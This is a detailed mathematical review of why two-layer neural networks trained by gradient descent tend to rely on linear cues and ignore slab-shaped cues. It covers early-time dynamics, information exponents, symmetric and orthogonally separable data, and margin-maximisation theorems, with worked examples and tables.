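*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that when only the hidden weights of a two-layer network are trained, its outputs initially stay close to those of a linear model trained with the same step size η. The average squared difference on the training data shrinks like a power of 1/d as the input dimension d grows. The agreement lasts for about d log d/η steps, which is long enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit if no direction in the data has very small variance. The theorem's only assumption about the labels is that they lie between −1 and 1.

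Its other conditions are more restrictive. The inputs must have mean zero. After a linear transformation that makes their coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variances, the coordinates must also be independent and have light tails. Both the number of examples and the number of hidden units must be at least of order d^(1+α), for some α between 0 and 1/4. The network is trained with squared loss, and its hidden units start in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero.

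Early in training, the network learns almost like a linear model because of the geometry of its inputs. It learns according to its neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs mainly through their inner product. In high dimensions, two independent inputs are almost perpendicular, and x·x′/d is typically about 1/√d in size. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is close to a constant plus a multiple of x·x′, which is the kernel of a linear model. The main step of the proof is to show that the remaining terms, even combined, are too small to matter in this phase.

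Hu and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units on inputs with 50 Gaussian coordinates. Its loss was indistinguishable from the linear model's for the first 1,000 steps, after which the network kept improving while the linear model stopped. Deeper networks trained to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 pictures behaved similarly.

The theorem does not strictly cover LSN, because it requires independent coordinates and in LSN x₁ determines whether x₂ is zero. Only these two of the d coordinates depend on each other, so the same argument probably still works. On LSN the best linear model is x₁ itself, which fits the labels exactly and leaves no squared error for the slab to correct. The theorem does not cover what the network learns next when the linear model leaves errors.

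Hu and colleagues' starting weights are also much larger than those in the LSN theorem, but the network learns the linear cue first in both settings. In Hu and colleagues' setting, the early phase resembles lazy training, though the network may leave that regime later. In the LSN theorem, the linear weight grows far beyond the combined size of all the starting weights, which is characteristic of the rich regime.

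Training the output weights as well adds one nonlinear quantity to the comparison model, the norm of the input. In LSN this norm contains a little information about the slab, since ‖x‖² includes x₂², which is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. But with 100 coordinates, the noise gives ‖x‖² a standard deviation of about 14, so a difference of 1 between the classes is very hard to detect.

### Why an even cue starts slowly

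A slab is an even function of x₂, meaning that changing the sign of x₂ doesn't change the label, so x₂ has no first-order correlation with the label. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) began the theory of information exponents, which describes how much this slows learning. For Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on a single direction z, the information exponent p is the degree of the first non-zero term when the label is expanded in the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. A linear cue has p = 1, and a 3-slab has p = 2, because z² is larger on average for positives. At the start, a unit's alignment with the right direction grows at a rate proportional to that alignment raised to the power p − 1. This rate is constant for p = 1, but for p = 2 it is proportional to the small alignment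 the unit already has by chance, just as the slab push on LSN is proportional to w₂. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the result that, when p is greater than 2, SGD that uses each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples.

For a 3-slab on its own, this delay is modest. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) gives the time to find the direction as roughly d^(p−1), up to logarithmic factors, which is about d for p = 2. The 5-slabs and 7-slabs are much harder to detect at the start. Their two classes have the same variance, so the average of y x₂² is also zero. For the 5-slab, the fourth power is the lowest even power whose average differs between the classes. This corresponds to p = 4 and about d³ examples, but the comparison is only approximate because the slab data are not Gaussian. This difficulty may help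 explain why a 7-slab lost to the linear cue even in two dimensions, where the factor √d gives the linear cue almost no advantage.

More recent work shows that the information exponent is not always the right measure, because it depends on SGD using each example once with small steps. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) studies how changing the learning rate, or using each example twice, can make SGD's behavior depend on a smaller number, the generative exponent. This is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is usually 1, except for even functions, where it is usually 2 and cannot be 1 because any transformation of an even function is still even.

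The generative exponent of a two-class problem is the same as its information exponent, because transforming a label with only two values just replaces +1 and −1 with two other numbers. A slab with equal class variances therefore keeps its higher exponent. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* describes exceptions to the usual values as carefully tuned and unstable under small changes. The equal variances look like tuning of this kind, and a slab with slightly unequal variances would have an exponent of 2.

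These exponents predict how quickly a network can find a direction it needs. In LSN, the network does not need the slab once it has learned the linear cue. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) extends the theory to labels that depend on several directions and describes SGD as learning them one after another, with long plateaus between them. Each new direction in that setting reduces the error left by the earlier ones. The theory therefore gives a reason for the linear cue to come first, but it does not predict that the network will ever learn the second of two perfect cues.

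## Why does training on symmetric data end in a linear classifier?

Lyu and colleagues study symmetric datasets, which contain (−x, −y) whenever they contain (x, y). They prove that if a straight boundary separates such data, a two-layer Leaky ReLU network without biases, trained indefinitely from small enough starting weights, almost always approaches an exactly linear function. On some of these datasets, the network relies on a second cue early in training, but that cue's share of the output later shrinks to zero.

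The result is limited evidence about ignored cues, because symmetry rules out most slab cues and a network of this kind could not represent the remaining ones on their own.

### The greatest margin belongs to a linear function

Let w* be the unit vector that separates the data with the greatest input margin, and let γ* be that margin. Lyu and colleagues first prove that, at any width of at least two units, every network with the greatest possible normalised margin is linear. Once its parameters are scaled to norm 1, it computes

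f(x) = (1 + α)/4 · (w*·x),

where α is the slope of the Leaky ReLU for negative inputs.

The proof starts from any network of norm 1 and replaces each unit, with output weight a and hidden weights w, by two units: (a, w)/√2 and (−a, −w)/√2. The norm stays the same, and the new output is ½[f(x) − f(−x)]. Since −x is also in the data with the label −y, the new margin on x is the average of the old margins on x and −x. The smallest margin on the dataset therefore cannot fall. The new network is also linear, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. Its output is

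½(1 + α)(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ)·x.

If a network has norm 1, the vector Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ has length at most ½, because 2|a|‖w‖ ≤ a² + ‖w‖². The normalised margin is therefore at most (1 + α)γ*/4. To reach this bound, all units with positive output weights must point along w*, and all units with negative output weights must point along −w*. The two groups must also be equally strong, or one class would have a smaller margin than the other. When both conditions hold, the original network is linear.

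This identifies the best network, but training might find another. An earlier general theorem guarantees only that, once the logistic loss is low enough, the parameters converge in direction to a point that meets the KKT conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a maximum of the normalised margin. A point can meet them without being a maximum. Lyu and colleagues show a symmetric dataset on which one such point has a bent boundary and a smaller margin than the linear solution. They had to follow training from its start to rule out such points.

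### Training in three phases

Their main theorem draws the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution and shrinks them all by a common factor. If the factor is small enough, gradient flow converges in direction to the linear classifier given by w*, with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1) for m units, which is 50% for two units and 99.8% for ten. How small the factor must be depends on the random draw, and the theorem doesn't specify a value. The theorem also makes the technical assumptions that no example is exactly perpendicular to the average of yx and that the kink in the Leaky ReLU doesn't cause gradient flow to branch near the aligned weights described below.

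In a four-point example, the positives are (2, 3) and (2, −1), and the negatives are their mirror images, (−2, −3) and (−2, 1). The first coordinate is a linear cue. The second is a perfect 4-slab cue because the classes alternate along it, with a negative at −3, a positive at −1, a negative at 1 and a positive at 3. Its average differs between the classes, 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, unlike the slabs in the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

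**Alignment.** While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and each unit moves independently of the others. Write μ for the average of yx over the data, which is (2, 1) here. Each unit then follows

dw/dt ≈ c a μ and da/dt ≈ c w·μ, with c = (1 + α)/4.

(The paper's constant is twice as large, apparently by mistake, but this only changes the unit of time.) The push on w is always a multiple of μ, whichever examples activate the unit, because the two examples in each mirrored pair have the same yx, and one passes through the unit with slope 1 and the other with slope α.

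Let p be the component of w along μ. The sum a + p grows exponentially, the difference a − p shrinks exponentially, and the rest of w hardly changes. Power iteration works the same way, since repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix leaves only the direction that grows fastest. By the time p has grown a thousandfold, the other components of w are about a thousandth of its size.

The initial sign of a + p determines a unit's final direction. If it is positive, the unit ends up along μ with a positive output weight, and otherwise along −μ with a negative one. The proof requires at least one unit of each kind. The theorem's failure probability is 2 · 2^−m, the probability that all m units are of the same kind.

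In the example, every unit now points along (2, 1) or (−2, −1). If the two groups are equally strong, the network computes a multiple of 2x₁ + x₂, so it relies on both coordinates.

As the outputs grow, some examples start to affect the gradient more than others, and the direction shared by the units in each group can change. The units in a group still point the same way and differ only in size. Because φ(cz) = cφ(z) for positive c, each group therefore computes the same function as a single unit. Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow preserves this arrangement, so the large network follows the path of a network with two units. Over any fixed period after alignment, the match becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero.

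The two-unit network converges in direction to the linear solution of greatest margin. At norm 1, its hidden weights are w*/2 and −w*/2 and its output weights are ½ and −½. (The paper prints ¼ instead of ½, which would not give norm 1.) This does not yet prove that the large network does the same, because the match between the two networks holds at a fixed time as the starting weights shrink, whereas the theorem fixes the starting weights and lets time go to infinity. Lyu and colleagues complete the argument by showing that once the parameters are large and close enough to a direction of locally greatest margin, gradient flow stays near that direction and converges to one with the same margin.

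For the four points, the best linear separator is w* = (1, 0), with an input margin of 2. The early direction (2, 1) has a margin of only 3/√5, or about 1.34. Calculating the path of the two-unit network with equally strong units gives approximately:

| Average logistic loss | Output's weight on x₁ | Output's weight on x₂ | Ratio of x₂ to x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (start) | near 0 | near 0 | 0.50 |
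| 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.000001 | 6.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0 (limit) | infinite | 0.27 | 0 |

The direction turns because the network soon classifies (2, 3) much more confidently than (2, −1). The loss on (2, 3) shrinks, so most of the remaining gradient comes from (2, −1), which lowers the weight on x₂. The two points' effects on this weight balance when (2, −1) counts three times as much as (2, 3) in the gradient, which happens when their outputs differ by ln 3. The weight on x₂ therefore settles at ln(3)/4, or about 0.27, while the weight on x₁ keeps growing, roughly like the logarithm of the training time.

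The weight on x₂ therefore shrinks only relative to the weight on x₁, and very slowly. At a loss of 0.01, where Shah and colleagues stopped training on LMS-5, the weight on x₂ would still be about a sixth of the weight on x₁. Randomising x₂ would leave accuracy at 100% throughout training. Randomising x₁ would lower accuracy to 50%, but the area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.7 however long training had lasted, because even a tiny weight on x₂ affects how the examples rank.

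In LSN, the network learns the linear cue in the first few steps and doesn't learn the slab. In this example, the network uses the second coordinate early on and stops using it only after long training. So a theorem about what a network learns first can't replace one about what it converges to, even when both cases end with the linear cue.

### A cue that the network could not use alone

A 3-slab cannot predict the labels of a symmetric dataset, because its label is the same at x₂ and −x₂, while symmetry requires the label to flip. The same holds for the 5-slabs and 7-slabs in the experiments, and for LSN. Mirroring the three points of LSN would add negatives at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and a positive at (1, 0). x₂ would then have the same distribution in both classes and give no information about the label. The theorem therefore does not apply to any of the datasets on which Shah and colleagues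 found that networks ignore a slab.

Slabs with an even number of intervals can survive the mirroring, but bias-free networks have another difficulty with them. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, start from the identity

φ(z) = (1 + α)/2 · z + (1 − α)/2 · |z|.

Summing over the units shows that a bias-free two-layer network of any width is a linear function plus an even one. An odd function changes sign when its input does, and the only odd functions such a network can represent are linear.

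However many hidden units it has, the network can't classify the four points by the slab alone, even if it uses |x₁| as a substitute for a constant, as the slab solution to LSN does. If it could, y f(x) and −y f(−x) would both be positive, so ½[f(x) − f(−x)] would also classify the points correctly. This function is linear, and since the network ignores the sign of x₁, it must be a multiple of x₂. But any multiple of x₂ has the same sign at 1 and 3, where the labels differ.

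With biases, four ReLU units are enough:

φ(−x₂) − φ(x₂) + 2φ(x₂ − 1) − 2φ(−x₂ − 1)

is 1 on both positives and −1 on both negatives. In the symmetric theorem, then, a lack of capacity excludes the slab rule, and no preference for simple cues is needed to explain its absence. A preference still shows in what the network could have kept. It could have gone on using x₂ linearly, or added a small even term such as |x₂| without making any errors, and training removes both in the limit. The experiments of Shah and colleagues are different in this respect, because their networks learned the slabs perfectly once the linear cue was gone.

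Zhang and colleagues also show that a ReLU or Leaky ReLU network can train in the same way as a linear network. They assume that the inputs are symmetric, the target is odd, and the units already lie along one direction in two equally strong groups. They do not assume that a straight boundary separates the classes. Under these conditions, the network learns exactly the same sequence of functions as a two-layer linear network, but (1 + α)/2 times as fast, so an ordinary ReLU network (α = 0) takes twice as long. In simulations from small random weights, which meet the alignment assumption only approximately, the weights differed from the prediction by less than 0.3%.

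If the input space is cut in half through the origin, each half contains one example from every mirrored pair. A ReLU unit that responds to only one half therefore receives the same average information as a linear unit that responds to the whole space. Lyu and colleagues' result then follows from known results on linear networks, although they prove the early alignment that Zhang and colleagues assume. Hajjar and Chizat obtain a similar reduction for infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases when the target is odd (*On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, 2022).

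The comparison also shows that x₂ fades slowly because of the logistic loss. With squared loss, the network converges to the ordinary least-squares solution. For the four points, that solution is x₁/2, which equals the label at every point, so the weight on x₂ goes to zero while the weight on x₁ stays finite.

Lyu and colleagues suggest making a dataset symmetric by adding the mirror image of every example, if a linear rule is known to have produced the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can do harm when the true rule is odd but not linear, because a bias-free two-layer network that might have fitted the original examples cannot fit them together with their mirror images. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a fan-shaped dataset whose classes alternate around the origin, which bias-free networks can fit only if they have more than two layers.

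Exact symmetry is rare in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on six points, with one moved a distance δ from its symmetric position. The network first found a nearly linear solution and stayed there for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ. It then learned a bent boundary that passed close to the data points. A small departure from symmetry can therefore change the final boundary from nearly linear to bent, though a training run of ordinary length may end too soon to show this.

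### When the network could have used the slab

Another theorem covers cases where the network has enough capacity to learn a nonlinear classifier. *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) studies datasets in which any two examples of the same class have a positive inner product and any two of different classes have an inner product of zero or less. Any single example, used as the weight vector of a linear classifier, therefore separates the classes. Phuong and Lampert train ReLU networks without biases by gradient flow, from small starting weights with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖.

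In the limit, the active units point in only two directions. One is w₊, the shortest vector whose inner product with every positive example is at least 1. The other, w₋, is the corresponding vector for the negatives. The network approaches a multiple of

u φ(w₊·x) − z φ(w₋·x),

with u and z at least zero. The theorem holds at any width p with probability at least 1 − 2^−p, for almost all datasets in which the examples closest to the margin in each class span the input space. Since w₊ and w₋ depend on different examples, they need not be opposite, and the boundary need not be straight.

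The four-point dataset meets these conditions. The two positive points have an inner product of 1, and the inner products between positive and negative points are −13, −5, −1 and −1. Here w₊ = (½, 0) and w₋ = (−½, 0), so an ordinary ReLU network also ends up depending only on x₁.

The theorem allows some 3-slabs. Suppose the positives are at (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), and the negatives are at (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The second coordinate is a perfect 3-slab. Four ReLU units without biases can use it to classify the data, because |x₂| − 0.45|x₁| is 0.35 on positives and −0.35 on negatives. The inner products have the required signs, and w₊ = (1, 0) and w₋ = (−1, 0). Unless this dataset is one of the rare exceptions, training ends in a function of x₁ alone, even though the network could have used the slab.

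This theorem matches the experiments better than the symmetric theorem does, but it needs a strong linear cue. It would not apply if the positive examples were at (1, 1.2) and (1, −1.2), because their inner product would be negative. It also does not cover LSN, where the noise coordinates give the inner products random signs.

Adding biases is one way to give the network enough capacity for the 4-slab. A bias acts like a hidden weight on an extra input that is always 1. No dataset stays symmetric after this change, because the mirror image of (x, 1) is (−x, −1), and the last entry can't be −1. Zhang and colleagues add that the maximum-margin separator for the extended data is not generally the same as the one for the original data. Phuong and Lampert's conditions are easier to preserve. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) points out that the extra input adds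 1 to every inner product, so the conditions still hold if the original inputs have large enough norms.

In the four-point example, adding biases raises the largest inner product between the classes from −1 to 0, which the theorem still allows. The directions become (2, 0, 1)/5 and (−2, 0, 1)/5, where the last entry is the bias, and neither gives any weight to x₂. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because two examples per class cannot span three dimensions. Phuong and Lampert think the spanning condition could be lifted. If so, the network would still end up ignoring the 4-slab, even with the biases that make it usable.

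Some evidence suggests that networks with biases also train like linear ones more generally. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in the rich regime in which adding biases made ReLU networks learn more like linear models. The networks in the symmetric theorem cannot represent a 4-slab because they have no biases, but this is probably not the only reason trained networks behave linearly.

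Phuong and Lampert tested their prediction under looser conditions by training a network of 100 units on 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using SGD with ordinary steps. After training, the matrix of hidden weights had effectively two independent directions. For most units, the cosine of the angle between the unit's weights and the predicted direction was above 0.9.

### Straight boundaries without the greatest margin

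A network whose hidden weights cluster into two directions can have a straight decision boundary even when its output is not linear. In *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) analyse Leaky ReLU networks whose output weights are fixed at v or −v. Suppose all units with output weight v have the same hidden weights w, and all the others have hidden weights u. The output is then a positive multiple of φ(w·x) − φ(u·x), where φ is the Leaky ReLU. Since φ always increases, the output is positive exactly when (w − u)·x is positive, so the boundary is straight. The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs. If the hidden weights instead vary within a distance r of their group's average, the boundary can deviate from a straight one only in a region that shrinks with r.

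Sarussi and colleagues prove that the units will cluster if, after some point in training, the inputs to all the units in a group have the same sign on any given training example. They observe this in experiments but do not prove that training reaches this state. Lyu and colleagues do not need this assumption because they derive the clustering from small starting weights.

The size of the starting weights can affect how straight the boundary is. In one experiment, Sarussi and colleagues trained a network with 100 units on linearly separable points in two dimensions. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the units formed two tight clusters and the boundary was almost straight. With a standard deviation of 30, the units did not cluster and the boundary was bent. Shah and colleagues saw no effect from changing the starting scale, but they only multiplied it by factors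 between 0.1 and 10.

On symmetric data, small starting weights lead to a straight boundary and also to the greatest margin. Lyu and colleagues show that the two can come apart. They take any linearly separable dataset with best separator w*, choose a unit vector v perpendicular to w*, and add three positive examples:

- Hw*, far out in the direction of w*;
- εw* + Kv, barely on the positive side and far off to one side;
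- εw* − Kv, barely on the positive side and equally far off to the other side.

For large enough H and K and small enough ε, gradient flow from small, balanced initial weights converges to ½φ(w*·x) with probability at least 1 − 2^−m. The decision boundary is linear, but the normalised margin is not the largest possible.

The far example dominates the average of yx and aligns the units with w*. Units with a positive output weight grow along w*, while those with a negative output weight grow along −w* only about α times as fast. The growth is slower because the activation of these units has its smaller slope on the far example. Since all the weights start tiny, the units with a negative output weight are still negligible when the others have become large. The failure probability 2^−m is the chance that no unit starts with a positive output weight. Once the units point closely enough along w*,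 the other two added examples activate them equally, and their gradient contributions along v and −v cancel. The slab's contributions cancel in the same way in LSN.

These two examples also resemble a slab, because they lie at K and −K along v with the original data between them. An even function of v·x would therefore classify them with a large output. Suppose the original data are a positive at (1, 0) and a negative at (−1, 0), with K = 10, ε = 0.01 and α = ½. The function ½φ(x₁) has a normalised margin of 0.005, because it outputs only ε/2 on the two examples. Adding two units that respond to x₂ and −x₂, and rebalancing the others, raises the normalised margin to about 0.29. The network can represent this bent solution, which has a far greater margin, but for large enough H, gradient flow still ends with the straight boundary.

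## Does maximising the margin favour the linear cue?

Shah and colleagues found that, in practice, networks use the linear cue and ignore the nonlinear one, a result they described as surprising. According to many results on separable data, gradient descent moves towards the classifier with the greatest margin. A boundary that bends around several cues can stay much further from the data than a straight one, so maximising the margin would seem to favour using every available cue.

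Take a dataset with m slab cues. The linear coordinate is x₁ = γy, so its classes lie at γ and −γ. Each of the other m coordinates is randomly +1 or −1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The straight boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance γ from every example. The bent boundary

4γx₁ + 2(|x₂| + … + |x_{m+1}|) = m

is at distance √(4γ² + m)/2, which is the most any boundary can achieve, since it is half the distance between a positive and a negative example. With γ = 1 and 100 slabs, the bent boundary is about five times as far from the data as the straight one.

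The puzzle arises because "margin" has two meanings. The bent boundary has the greater input margin, but training with the logistic loss tends to increase the normalised margin, which penalises larger weights. The linear cue gives the larger normalised margin, as the following table shows for γ = 1.

| Number of slabs | Input margin, linear cue only | Input margin, all cues | Normalised margin, linear cue only | Normalised margin, all cues |
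|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The network with all cues computes the difference between the two sides of the bent boundary. It uses the units φ(xᵢ) and φ(−xᵢ) for each slab, one constant unit, and the pair φ(x₁ + 1) and φ(1 − x₁) for the linear cue. (The linear solution's normalised margin was 0.25 in networks without biases. Biases raise it to 0.35.)

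Every slab adds the same amount to the output, so the output of m slabs grows like m. The gradients of different slabs are perpendicular, so the length of their combined gradient grows like √m. The input margin depends on the output divided by the length of this gradient, so it also grows like √m. The sum of squared weights grows like m, because each slab needs its own units. The normalised margin divides the output by this sum, so the factors of m cancel and adding slabs does not increase it.

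Spreading a single unit's weight over many slabs doesn't increase the normalised margin. If the unit's vector of slab weights has length 1, the terms it sums for a positive example have random signs, so the sum's average size is at most 1 however many slabs there are. Linear cues don't cancel in this way. If a dataset had m linear cues, each with value γy, one unit could combine them into a cue with value √m·γy without a longer weight vector, which would increase the normalised margin.

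### The limit for very wide networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, connect this margin to training. They describe an infinitely wide network as a distribution over hidden units (w, b, a), with hidden weights w, bias b and output weight a. Each unit's contribution depends on its direction and is proportional to its squared length. After rescaling, the network becomes a distribution ν over directions of length 1, and its output is the average

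f(x) = E[a φ(w·x + b)], with (w, b, a) drawn from ν.

The greatest normalised margin is the largest value that the smallest y f(x) can take over all such distributions. Finding it is a convex problem, even though training the network is not.

Their main theorem concerns gradient flow on the logistic loss, or any loss with a similar exponential tail. The starting distribution must include units in every direction. If the distribution over directions and the relative weight of each example in the gradient both converge, the limiting distribution has the greatest normalised margin.

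The proof follows two processes that act on each other. At any time, the examples have relative weights p in the gradient. Define a direction's score as the average of y a φ(w·x + b) over the examples, weighted by p. A unit with a high score grows faster: in a suitably rescaled time, its squared length grows roughly like exp(4 × score × time). In the long run, only the directions with the highest score keep a share of the network. Meanwhile the outputs grow, and the logistic loss gives almost all the weight to the examples with the smallest y f(x). The limit therefore satisfies two conditions:

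- every unit that remains has the highest possible score under p;
- every example with positive weight has the smallest value of y f(x).

Together these conditions guarantee that the margin is the largest possible. The starting units must cover every direction so that the best ones are included. If all the units started with the same parameters, they would stay identical, and the limit would usually not have the largest margin.

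Chizat and Bach do not prove that training converges, and they give no rate. A rough calculation suggests that the network approaches the limit very slowly. If the directions stay fixed, the total squared length grows in proportion to ln(1/loss). A unit with a score of zero stops growing, so its share shrinks like 1/ln(1/loss), and the share of a unit with a positive score shrinks more slowly still. Lowering the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 only triples ln(1/loss), so even a unit with a score of zero would keep about a third of its earlier share. Units can also turn towards better directions, which speeds up the approach to the limit, but a network that stops at a loss of 0.01 could still be far from it.

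The main theorem also requires a differentiable activation, such as the square of a ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, Chizat and Bach prove a weaker version with further conditions. The loss must be an average over a full distribution with a bounded density, not over a finite sample, and the two classes must be a positive distance apart. The scores must also converge, along with their gradients, to a smooth enough limit. Chizat and Bach call this last assumption arguably too strong and say they state the theorem to point out open technical questions.

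### Low-dimensional dependence

Morwani and colleagues used this limit to prove that wide networks ignore slab cues. They first needed a definition of simplicity bias that does not require a list of cues, so that it could also apply to real image features. A network f shows low-dimensional dependence if there is a projection P onto a small subspace of the d-dimensional input, with P⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it, such that:

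- the dimension of the subspace is much smaller than d;
- f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two examples x and x′;
- another model trained only on P⊥x reaches high accuracy.

The second condition applies the swap test to everything outside the subspace. The third requires the discarded part to contain something useful, since any good classifier should ignore pure noise. The definition doesn't specify how close "≈" has to be, which matters in the lazy regime.

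Their theorem applies to the independent features model, in which the coordinates are independent of one another once the label is known:

p(x, y) = r(y) q₁(x₁|y) q₂(x₂|y) ⋯ q_d(x_d|y).

LSN and LMS-k both have this form. The theorem adds three assumptions about where the coordinates can lie:

- Positives have x₁ ≥ γ and negatives have x₁ ≤ −γ, and both classes come arbitrarily close to these limits.
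- On every other coordinate, the possible values include 0 for negatives and both −1 and +1 for positives, so no single threshold separates the classes.
- On at least one of the other coordinates, the classes never overlap, so that coordinate could classify the data perfectly.

The second assumption allows noise coordinates as well as slabs, provided the noise can take these values. The third ensures the ignored cue is useful. The result allows arbitrarily many slabs and still holds after a rotation of the data.

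### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that γ ≥ 1, that the data have a bounded density and bounded support, and that the network is infinitely wide and starts in the rich regime. If gradient flow on the logistic loss converges and meets the conditions of the ReLU theorem, Morwani and colleagues show that only two directions remain, each with half of the total:

- w = (γ, 0, …, 0)/√(2(1 + γ²)), b = 1/√(2(1 + γ²)), a = 1/√2;
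- w = (−γ, 0, …, 0)/√(2(1 + γ²)), b = 1/√(2(1 + γ²)), a = −1/√2.

The network then computes

f(x) = [φ(γx₁ + 1) − φ(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

This function has kinks at x₁ = ±1/γ, but its decision boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0. Swapping the other coordinates does not change its output at all.

The proof bounds the margin of any network, which is its smallest y f(x). For any weights p on the examples that add up to 1, the margin is at most the weighted average of y f(x). That average is also an average of the scores of the network's units, so it is at most the highest score of any possible unit. If some p makes this highest score equal to the margin of the two-unit network, no other network can have a greater margin.

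One slab is enough to see how this works. Take the three points (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), both positive, and (−γ, 0), which is negative, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. (The paper's formula for the weights has the two classes the wrong way round.) For a unit of total length 1, the product of |a| and the length of (w, b) is largest, at ½, when both equal 1/√2. It is therefore enough to consider units with hidden part (u₁, u₂, β)/√2, where (u₁, u₂, β) has length 1. A unit with a positive output weight scores

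½ [¼φ(γu₁ + u₂ + β) + ¼φ(γu₁ − u₂ + β) − ½φ(β − γu₁)].

The last term can only lower the score, so leaving it out gives an upper bound. There are then two cases.

If the unit is active on both positive points, their slab contributions cancel, and the bound is (γu₁ + β)/4. This is at most √(1 + γ²)/4, with equality only when u₂ = 0 and (u₁, β) points in the direction of (γ, 1).

If the unit is active on only one of the positive points, the slab contributes to the bound, but the other point does not. The bound is then (γu₁ + |u₂| + β)/8, which is at most √(γ² + 2)/8. This maximum is always smaller than the one for a unit active on both points.

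The best unit found this way has β − γu₁ proportional to 1 − γ². When γ ≥ 1, this is zero or negative, so the unit is inactive on the negative point and the omitted term is zero. This step of the proof requires γ ≥ 1.

For a unit with a negative output weight, only the negative point helps. The same reasoning gives the bound √(1 + γ²)/4, reached only when u₂ = 0 and (u₁, β) points along (−γ, 1). Any weight on the slab shortens the part of the unit that responds to the negative point.

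The two-unit network outputs √(1 + γ²)/4 on positives and −√(1 + γ²)/4 on the negative, so its margin equals the highest score. No other network achieves this, because every unit in a best network must have the highest score. Only these two directions have that score, and giving them unequal shares would make the output smaller for one class.

With more slabs, the proof uses all the positive points with x₁ = γ and slab values ±1, sharing a total weight of ½, and the single negative point at (−γ, 0, …, 0). Let c = γu₁ + β, let X be the random sum of the unit's slab inputs, and let s be the length of its slab weights. Morwani and colleagues bound the average of φ(c + X) with Chebyshev's inequality. A shorter route starts from φ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, which gives

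E φ(c + X) ≤ ½(c + √(c² + s²)).

Since c² ≤ (1 + γ²)(1 − s²), the right-hand side is at most √(1 + γ²), with equality only when s = 0. Putting any weight on the slabs therefore lowers the highest achievable score.

The remaining examples don't affect the result. The output of the two-unit network grows with x₁, so examples further from the boundary have a larger y f(x) and leave its margin unchanged. They can't increase the margin of any competing network either.

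The argument so far identifies the classifier with the greatest margin, and that part of the theorem is solid. Whether training reaches this classifier is less certain, because the last condition of the ReLU theorem requires the gradient of the score to be continuous, and that appears to fail on these datasets. In the limit, only examples with x₁ = γ or x₁ = −γ keep any weight, and half of that weight lies on the plane x₁ = −γ. When a unit responds to x₁ alone, changing its bias moves its kink across that plane, so half of the weight switches on at once and the gradient jumps. Chizat and Bach point out that the condition fails for much the same reason when the limiting weights sit on separate points.

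If so, the theorem's conditions can never all hold at once, and its statement about training applies to no case. The conclusion may still be true, and a different proof might not need this condition. Lyu and colleagues prove convergence for networks of finite width without assuming it, though only on symmetric data.

### When the linear cue is weak

The theorem says nothing about γ < 1, but the three points show what happens there. The calculations below are not in either paper.

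The best unit for γ ≥ 1 would now be active on the negative point and lose some of its score. The best unit that uses only the linear cue therefore has a smaller bias, which puts its kink exactly on the negative point. It scores

γ / (2√(1 + γ²)).

The best unit that uses the slab is active on just one of the positive points, and its kink also passes through the negative point. With k = 2γ/√(1 + γ²), it scores

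√(k² + 1)/8,

as long as γ is at most 1/√3. Above that value, no unit that uses the slab beats the best linear one.

The linear score equals k/4. The slab unit therefore wins when √(k² + 1) > 2k, which means k² < 1/3, or

γ < 1/√11 ≈ 0.30.

This threshold is exact for the three points. The linear solution can have the largest margin only if its positive and negative units score equally, which requires each class to have a total weight of ½. The two positive points mirror each other, so we need only consider equal weights for them. With these weights, some unit scores higher than the linear ones whenever we are below the threshold, so another network has a larger margin.

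The next table compares the greatest normalised margins.

| γ | Linear cue only | Slab only | Any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 0.3015 (threshold) | 0.144 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| 0.2 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

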